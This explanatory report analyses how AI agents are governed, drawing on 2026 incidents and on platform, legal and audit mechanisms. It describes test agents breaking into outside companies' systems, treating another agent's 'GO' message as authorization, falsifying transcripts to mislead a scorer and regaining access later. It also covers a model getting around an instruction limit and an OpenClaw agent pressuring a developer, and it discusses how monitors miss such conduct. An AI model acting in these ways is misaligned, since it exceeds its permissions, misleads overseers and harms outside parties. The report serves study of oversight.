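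In OpenAI's incident, the evidence was split between companies. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into systems at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Hugging Face had detected the attack but hadn't connected it to OpenAI, and OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done. The companies found the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI came across Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. The files were in an account at a third company, and the agents had also worked from an application hosted at a fourth.

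A platform's record of its own agents can be wrong too. Two staff members of METR, which independently evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale, to try to mislead the program that scored the test. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, so they don't address that claim.

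### An alert that didn't stop the test

The stress test of auto mode showed that classifiers can misjudge what a user has authorized. People with more time and information also misjudge this.

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to the security test and found that the agents were exchanging messages through a service they shared. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, heavy agent activity made the service fail. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again.

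An internal team had observed some of the same behavior in late May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the improvised message board or how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the technical report, says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signs should have led to an earlier response.

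The right decision on 27 June was less obvious then than it is now. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking exercise, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working as intended. An always-on assistant creates the same difficulty whenever a harmful action resembles its job. For example, a payment to a fraudster looks much like any other payment. The July decision is harder to excuse because people inside OpenAI had by then come across the message board at least twice. OpenAI says it is introducing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who has to respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart.

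### Consent that has gone stale

A platform can check whether a permission exists and whether anyone has revoked it, but not whether the user would still give it. The joinery's owner may have fallen out with a supplier, or let the assistant share files with a designer for a project that has ended, and never thought to change the settings.

Suppose 3 percent of standing permissions become unwanted each month without anyone revoking them. After a year without a review, 31 percent (1 − 0.97^12) would be unwanted. If every permission expired after three months unless the owner renewed it, the share would stay below about 9 percent, as long as the owner thought about each renewal.

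A platform's records may lack facts that it could otherwise check. Ding and colleagues propose a test that scores how an agent changes and repairs its stored state, whereas most tests score the quality of its answers. Their pilot gives examples of details that are needed to govern that state but that current memory software doesn't expose. If the software stores a permission but doesn't expose who granted it or when it ends, the platform can't enforce limits on either.

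Corrupted state is more dangerous than stale state because the platform may treat an attacker's text as the user's settled preference. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a live OpenClaw assistant in which corrupting any one of three kinds of stored state raised the average success rate of harmful actions from 24.6 percent to between 64 and 74 percent.

In OpenAI's incident, some access lasted beyond the run in which agents had obtained it. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running a different model, used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access. Someone who examined only the second test's instructions and permissions would have had no reason to expect this.

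An agent can also accept permission from a party with no right to give it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which should make this mistake rarer, but a platform can also refuse to accept permission from any text the model reads. Duet does this by putting its approval card outside the model.

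### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Suppose the assistant may pay up to €3,000 at a time. It finds a used planing machine for €9,000, and the seller agrees to four installments of €2,250. Each payment is below the limit and goes to an approved account, so a check that examines each payment separately passes all four. A check that adds them up would show that the assistant has spent three times the limit on one machine.

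OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying, where earlier models tended to stop and return to the user. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this behavior. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but its benchmark's instructions called for a public submission, and the model made one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

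OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added *sequence-level monitoring*, in which a monitor reviews the whole run of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests, and it trained this model to retain instructions over long runs after finding that its models got worse at this as runs went on.

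OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low severity. It gives no rates, and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same actions in the replay. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The label "low severity" seems generous for that command, since it did no damage only because it happened to time out.

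OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The company was reporting on its own monitor, which may have missed some cases. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor conservative and has been tuning it to interrupt less. On an always-on assistant, each interruption could leave a job waiting until the user wakes up, and the user might then approve the alert without checking it, as people do with approval prompts.

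The pause also has to come early enough. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has expected responders to halt the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An assistant that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, and any one of them could be a payment. OpenAI is working toward automatic shutdown for severe cases. A platform could likewise pause assistants first and investigate afterward, but that would interrupt more legitimate jobs, including some with a deposit paid and the balance still due.

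A company must also know where all its agents are running to be able to stop them. OpenAI says staff had reported that all work involving the affected family of models was shut down by 23 July. Six days later, the company found another version from that family still in light use and shut it down.

### Settings that nobody had verified

Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. In each test, Claude had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic believed this. The machines did have internet access, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems.

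Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 500 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding even one.

Because the prompt ruled out internet access, the models mostly treated the real organizations as part of the exercise. They differed in how they responded to evidence that the organizations were real. Opus 4.7 kept going in all four of its runs, even though its reasoning had identified the target as real. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Software it published ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

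The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic calls its review proactive, but it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support this objection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

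Anthropic halted its security tests on the day the review began. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that the company also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists further changes, including tighter containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers, and moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

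Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior fits what their developers intend. Correct settings would have prevented the three incidents with Irregular, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) then discussed a case where they weren't enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test with a misconfigured task that has no permitted solution.

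In OpenAI's incident, several assumptions failed together.

| What the tests depended on | What happened | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents couldn't reach the internet. | They reached it and broke into outside systems. | Two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, with regular automated tests |
| Agents worked apart from one another. | About 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. | Stronger isolation, and training to distrust unauthorized instructions |
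| Agents would stop when a task was impossible. | They rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent came from the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. | Rewards in training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
| Monitors would flag dangerous behavior. | The monitors weren't running on these tests. | Mandatory monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests |

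The counts of agents and messages come from Wijk and colleagues, and the rest from OpenAI. The outside researchers worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 in free credits for its models. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. Their review did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so it is not evidence that the changes in the last column work.

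OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have made a large difference. In a test it built after the incident, adding those products' harness and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It ran these checks with hindsight, so its safeguards may do worse against an incident it hasn't anticipated. But if its monitoring was as good as it says, turning it on was more urgent than improving it.

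Settings also change over time. OpenAI warns that a company can't establish a security guarantee once and rely on it, because several unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap. The joinery's platform could test its payment check every night by having a dummy assistant try to pay an unapproved dummy account, and page an engineer if the payment went through. This would catch an update that had disabled the check, but not a gap that nobody had thought to test for.

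### The same mistake at every customer

A platform may use one action classifier for millions of users. If the classifier misclassifies a new kind of forged invoice, it will tend to make the same mistake at every firm that receives one. Separate reviewers also make mistakes, but a forgery that fools one may not fool another.

Suppose 1,000 firms each receive the same forged invoice for €2,000, and the chance of missing it is 10 percent. In one case, a single classifier makes one decision for all of them. In the other, each firm has its own reviewer, and the reviewers' errors are independent.

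| | One shared classifier | 1,000 separate reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that pay | 100 | 100 |
| Average total loss | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Chance that no firm pays | 90% | Practically zero |
| Chance that more than 130 firms pay | 10% | About 0.1% |
| Loss if every firm pays | €2 million, a 10% chance | €2 million, practically impossible |

The average is the same because each firm has a 10 percent chance of paying either way. The worst case differs because the firms with the shared classifier all pay together. With n firms, a miss rate of p, and a correlation of ρ between the errors at any two firms, the variance in the number that pay is

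n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average. It is about 9 firms when the correlation ρ is 0 and 300 when ρ is 1. When ρ is only 0.1, it is already 95, ten times its value for independent reviewers.

Real systems fall between the two extremes. The same classifier may receive different emails and orders at different firms, and separate reviewers may be fooled by the same trick. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers refused only six of the 116 that the classifier allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. A second check helps most when it fails for different reasons, and OpenAI now recommends multiple independent controls for each security objective. A fixed list of account numbers would suit the joinery because no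 wording in an invoice can change how the list is applied.

Equal averages also matter less when the losses happen at the same time. A payment company that can refund 100 firms may not be able to refund 1,000. And the averages stay equal only if the fraudster can't learn from his results. With a shared classifier, he can learn from one successful forgery what is likely to work at every other firm.

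Defenders of central oversight can reply that a central fix also reaches everyone at once. Suppose the forgeries arrive at 100 firms a day for ten days, and the platform corrects its classifier after the second day. If the classifier initially misses the forgery, 200 firms pay instead of 1,000. Averaged over the chances that it misses or catches the forgery, 20 firms pay. With separate reviewers, the average is still 100, unless the firms warn one another. The shared classifier therefore reduces the average number of firms that pay to a fifth of that figure, and its worst case is about twice the usual result with separate reviewers.

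This reply is strong when somebody notices the problem quickly and the harm arrives slowly. Anthropic's misconfigured tests went unnoticed from April to July. If all 1,000 forgeries arrived in one night, a correction two days later would protect none of the firms. A correction can also introduce new errors for everyone. When Anthropic updated auto mode after Apollo Research's attacks, the classifier improved overall but let through a few attacks that the old version had caught. A platform could try each update on a small share of its customers first, though the rest would wait longer for the fix.

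## Self-hosted agents and the platform's own interests

A platform can correct a shared classifier for all its customers at once, but a self-hosted agent has no platform. If the joinery's owner runs an agent on her workshop computer, no company can block its payments. When she uses a company's assistant instead, the company sets the assistant's limits, but it will correct the classifier only if it has a reason to, and it also benefits when she uses the assistant more.

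### OpenClaw

The best-known self-hosted agent is OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025 and settled on its current name at the end of January 2026, after several others, including Clawdbot. OpenClaw is a harness that the user installs on her own machine, connects to a language model and instructs through an ordinary messaging app. Fortune (2026) reports that it keeps its memories in simple text files on the user's hardware, not in a company's cloud.

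By mid-February 2026, OpenClaw had 600 code contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share software (Willison, 2026). Starring a project takes one click, so the number of stars reflects curiosity more than use. Nobody has a full list of the people who run OpenClaw, which is good for their privacy but means nobody can warn them all about a fault.

In January, software engineer Chris Boyd had OpenClaw compile a news digest and send it to him at 5:30 every morning, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). He then gave it access to iMessage, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and wrote to random contacts. Boyd called the software half-baked, but the damage also depended on the iMessage access, which the news digest didn't need.

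Agents can also harm people who never installed one. In February Willison described an agent that publicly attacked an open-source developer's reputation to pressure him into accepting its code. Willison asked anyone running something like OpenClaw not to let it do this. He could do little more than ask, because no company could switch such agents off.

Security flaws are also harder to fix in self-hosted agents. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, describes a flaw called ClawJacked that let malicious websites take over agents running on people's own computers. The project released a fix, but each user had to install it. If 100,000 people ran a flawed version and half of the remaining users updated each week, 6,250 would still be exposed after four weeks. A hosted platform could have updated all of them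 in a day.

On 15 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. According to Fortune, he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project's server and had also heard from Mark Zuckerberg. OpenClaw was to move to a foundation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). In a post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), Steinberger wrote that he now wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use" and that this would take much more thought about safety. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw, released at the end of August, was easier to install but still left its sandbox off by default.

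### Who can still stop a self-hosted agent

The model's provider, the services an agent uses, the computer's operating system and the law can each limit part of what the agent does, even without a platform.

The model's provider can refuse to answer the agent's requests. Anthropic used this power on 4 April 2026, when it stopped letting subscribers use their plans' allowances through OpenClaw. They had to pay separately, and The Next Web (2026) reports that some faced costs up to 50 times higher. Steinberger, by then at OpenAI, called the change a betrayal of open-source developers. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored support for outside harnesses in May but gave them a separate monthly credit. The dispute was about computing resources, which agents use far faster than people do. A provider could cut off a dangerous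 agent in the same way, but the agent's owner could then switch to another company's model or run a freely available one on her own computer.

A connected service can limit what an agent does there. If iMessage had allowed Boyd's agent ten messages an hour, sending 500 would have taken more than two days, giving him time to notice. A read-only bank login is another such limit. Some services also set rules for agents. Amazon's conditions, as ConductAtlas quotes them, require an agent to answer truthfully when asked whether it is a computer, and forbid it from getting around a block. But each service protects only itself, and it may not recognize an agent that uses an ordinary browser on its owner's computer.

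The operating system can keep the agent out of certain files or confine it to a separate user account. This is the strongest of these limits for data on the machine, but the owner can remove it, and an agent with administrator rights may be able to too. It also does not stop the agent from making payments through websites it is allowed to visit.

The law mostly acts on people and organizations, after the harm is done. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies and banks. A government can inspect those, but checking every private computer would be much harder. A court can make an agent's owner pay for damage, but the victim first has to find out whose agent it was.

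### The case for running it yourself

Supporters of self-hosting think it is good that no platform is involved. Battelle Media's *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?* (2026) quotes the technology writer Om Malik, who says OpenClaw's intelligence "lives on your machine" and needs no subscription or permission. Battelle Media itself worries that if agents run on the business models of today's large companies, people may never learn what an agent that worked only for them could do.

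Privacy is one reason to self-host. Steinberger describes OpenClaw's foundation as a home for people who want to own their data. The joinery's emails, notes and passwords would stay in the workshop, and no company would hold a complete copy. But Malik's description is accurate only if the model also runs on her machine. If she uses a company's model, the harness sends the provider the text of an invoice each time the model has to process it, so the provider receives a good deal of the firm's correspondence.

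Control is a stronger reason. The owner could open the text file that holds the assistant's memory and delete the false account number from March, while a user of Dots can't delete individual memories. She could also add a gate like the one in Dhuri's experiment, without waiting for a platform to offer it, to block every payment to an account that isn't on a fixed list. But someone would have to write the gate, keep it running and make sure the agent couldn't edit the list.

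Self-hosting also means that no single company can withdraw the assistant or loosen its settings overnight. The code is open, so others can continue developing it if the foundation takes it in a direction they dislike. Independence from the companies that supply models is harder, as OpenClaw's users learned in April. OpenAI sponsors the project and employs its creator. This doesn't give OpenAI control of the code, but it makes OpenClaw less clearly an alternative to the large companies.

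These are good reasons for someone who can secure a computer and gives the agent work that is easy to undo. They are weaker for an owner who wants it to pay invoices, because she would have to do the work of a platform's security staff. Technical skill doesn't seem to be enough. Boyd was a software engineer, and Yue had tested her agent on other equipment before it deleted her mail, according to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* (2026). If the joinery's owner does self-host, her safest arrangement is probably a separate computer and a bank login that can only prepare payments. The bank would then hold each payment until she approved it.

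### When a looser limit pays

A company that hosts an assistant can enforce limits on it, but has reasons to keep them loose because it earns money from use and competes on convenience. Competition is strong. The Indian Express lists startups such as Instinct, which raised $1 billion in its latest funding round, alongside the large companies. The host also chooses the limits itself and publishes much of the data on how well they work.

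Shopping on Muse shows how a safeguard can reduce a company's income. UA.News reports in *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store* that Zuckerberg expects Meta to earn a small commission on transactions. Tyagi reports in *Amazon, Meta Reportedly Discuss Restoring Muse Shopping Bot Access* that Zuckerberg has said more than a quarter of active users shop with Muse and spend over $200 per purchase on average. If the commission were 1 percent, Meta would lose about $2 when a user abandoned a $200 purchase at the approval prompt, but without the prompt the user could lose $200 on a purchase she never wanted.

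The two-dollar task can show how far the interests of a platform and its users might diverge. A strict check (the first stage of Anthropic's classifier alone) was better than a lenient one (both stages) once a harmful action cost more than about $780. That calculation counted the whole loss. Suppose instead that the platform bears only a share *s* of it, through refunds and lost customers, but bears the full $2 for every false block because blocked users complain or leave. With L for the loss from a harmful action, the platform does better with the strict check only if

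L > (0.085 − 0.004) × $2 ÷ [s × 0.002 × (0.17 − 0.066)], which is about $780 ÷ s

If the platform bears 10 percent of the loss, the threshold rises to about $7,800. For any loss between $780 and $7,800, the platform would choose the lenient check even though the strict one would be better overall. The platform's share can also be above 100 percent. If a theft makes the news, the platform might lose many more customers than the one whose money was stolen, and it would then be stricter than is good for its users.

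Some limits have survived the competition. Muse asks for approval before each purchase, even though every prompt gives the user a chance to change her mind. Anthropic doesn't let Duet trade securities, even if the user wants it to. A mistake in either case would be expensive and easy to blame on the company. Companies probably have less incentive to enforce limits against small or hidden losses, such as an overpriced order that nobody notices.

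### Automatic approval becomes the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. An action classifier would then decide whether to allow most of the actions that users previously had to approve.

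Anthropic's main reason is safety, since it found in tests that people click through prompts and that the classifier stops far more of the dangerous commands than they do. It also says that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long jobs running for hours, so those models are more worth paying for. Because safety and revenue both favored this decision, we can't tell from it how Anthropic would choose if they conflicted.

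Some details suggest that safety mattered. Anthropic stopped charging these users for the classifier's extra computation, so they no longer had a financial reason to avoid it. Users who had set a different default kept it, and anyone can switch back.

The October extension has less published evidence behind it. Anthropic says its published data are specific to Claude Code, though it used what it learned to strengthen auto mode in all its products. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a person who sends a private document to the wrong customer can't take it back. Anthropic planned to email the administrators of Enterprise customers before changing their default, so large companies could object first, but a sole trader on a Pro plan has no administrator to review the change.

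Anthropic also chose which safety tests to commission. It hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 attacks ten times each against several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. The Claude results are weak evidence for auto mode because its classifier had almost nothing to stop: only 0.09 percent of attacks on those models succeeded even with all permission checks bypassed. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its reviewer, 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded, so the reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

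The test therefore supports the claim that Claude models resist these attacks well, but it gives little information about the limit Anthropic was making the default. Anthropic published all of these figures and noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer, but a company can report its results honestly and still choose tests and headlines that favor its product.

### A promise to pause

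Safety and competition did conflict when Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more dangerous models. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

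The argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals. This is a serious argument, but every company can use it. If they all do, none of them will pause, even if each would prefer that they all pause.

The revision shows that a company can remove a limit on itself when competition makes the limit a disadvantage. It is only indirect evidence about Duet, because the policy concerns model development, not an assistant's permission to pay bills. Dropping the pledge also didn't rule out pausing, and Anthropic did pause some training after its incidents that summer.

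### Amazon's block on Muse

A company can also use a limit against a competitor, which makes it hard to tell protection from self-interest. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's position that outside shopping apps should operate openly and respect a store's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. Amazon also had more specific objections, most of which could be addressed by something narrower than a complete block.

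| Amazon's objection | A narrower remedy |
|---|---|
| Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use its store. | Advance notice or an agreement |
| Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. | A label on every request |
| Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. | An access token that Amazon issues and can revoke |
| Muse scrapes account data. | Access only to the pages that an order needs |
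| Agents bypass Amazon's personalized shopping pages. | None that keeps the agent's own choice of products |

Meta had already said that it puts the credentials in secure storage, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. This doesn't contradict Amazon's claim that Meta stores them. The two companies disagree about whether Meta should hold them at all, and the customer's consent may not settle that for Amazon.

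Amazon also has commercial reasons. It sells its own shopping agents, including Buy for Me, which shops at other companies' stores. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports Amazon's claim that this agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so Amazon is at least asking Meta to follow a rule it says it follows. But Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) had already described Amazon as investing in its own AI tools instead of opening its store to outside agents.

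The negotiations between Meta and Amazon suggest that money matters a great deal. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks, who say that search results and advertising are two of the main issues. An agent that goes straight to a product may skip the advertisements, which bring Amazon $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10 percent of its revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". In late November the companies hadn't reached a deal, and it wasn't clear whether they would.

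This doesn't prove that the security concerns are a pretext. They may be easier to settle than the concerns about advertising, and the companies are also negotiating how Muse would connect. The terms of a deal, if they make one, would be clearer evidence. If Muse returns with a label and a revocable token, the block will have made shopping through it safer. But if Muse has the same access to credentials as before and Amazon gets a share of the revenue, the security objections will look much less important than Amazon said they were.

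Courts are still working out whether a user's permission is enough when a store refuses her agent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court let a site's operator revoke an outside company's access even though users had willingly shared their logins. The company broke the federal anti-hacking law by continuing after a formal demand to stop. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser agent, and Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a court issued a preliminary order requiring Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon accounts. According to Digital Trends, a later ruling weakened Amazon's position under the anti-hacking law, and Constantin says that Amazon now relies on contract law against both companies.

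That change could matter to customers, because Amazon's warning to Muse users refers to conditions they accepted. A joinery owner who sends an agent to Amazon to buy screws may therefore be breaking her own agreement with the company, however carefully Meta has limited the agent.

### Four outside checks

Users can't easily verify a platform's limits, so they would have to rely on someone else to do it. The White House accord of September 2026 has the widest backing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, so it covers the companies behind Duet, Gemini Spark, Muse and Dots. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with enough access could verify that Muse's approval prompt can't be switched off, or that a company's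 monitors are running. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would mainly risk its reputation.

*Embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside a company, could find out more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having them without waiting for others. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could compare a company's published error rates with the raw records, ask for the false block rate that Anthropic left out when it reported Apollo Research's results, and check that safeguards work on the live product as well as in tests. The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident showed how much such access can reveal in a few days. Evaluators can't compel a company to fix what they find. Their influence depends on being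 free to publish, and the company can end the arrangement.

Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Because the law would require them, a company couldn't withdraw as it can from a pledge, and the state could act against one that refused. The duty would also apply to competitors, which answers the argument that a careful company only falls behind. How much the audits would reveal about assistants depends on the standard auditors apply. If they check a company against its own safety policy, they can establish whether it kept its promises but not whether those promises were strong enough, and the company could pass by weakening the policy first. An auditor who tested payments on the live product would learn more about the joinery's risk. The first audits are more than a year away, and people are already giving these assistants access to their money.

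Autonomy certificates are the most specific of the four and the furthest from use. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent with an *autonomy case*, an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. A government agency, a nonprofit or a for-profit company would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the agent's tools or environment changed, the developer might have to renew the certificate, though renewal could be faster for minor updates.

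A certifier could confirm that an assistant asks before it makes a payment, but not whether the user reads the question or whether the assistant's notes contain a false account number. Certificates would also be difficult to renew for assistants that change this often. Duet's 6,000 apps alone make about 18 million possible pairs, so a certifier would have to approve kinds of tools instead of testing every combination. A for-profit certifier would also have a reason to be lenient if developers could choose and pay it.

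Under the proposal, the certifier can refuse a certificate but can't stop an uncertified agent. Services could turn such agents away. Feng and colleagues want the certificate stored where other agents and developers can read it, so a bank could require one before accepting a payment. Such requirements would also apply to self-hosted agents, which the other three checks largely miss. But people who built their own agents would have to get them certified themselves, and renew the certificate whenever they added a tool. A store that sells its own shopping agent could also set requirements that its rivals find hard to meet.
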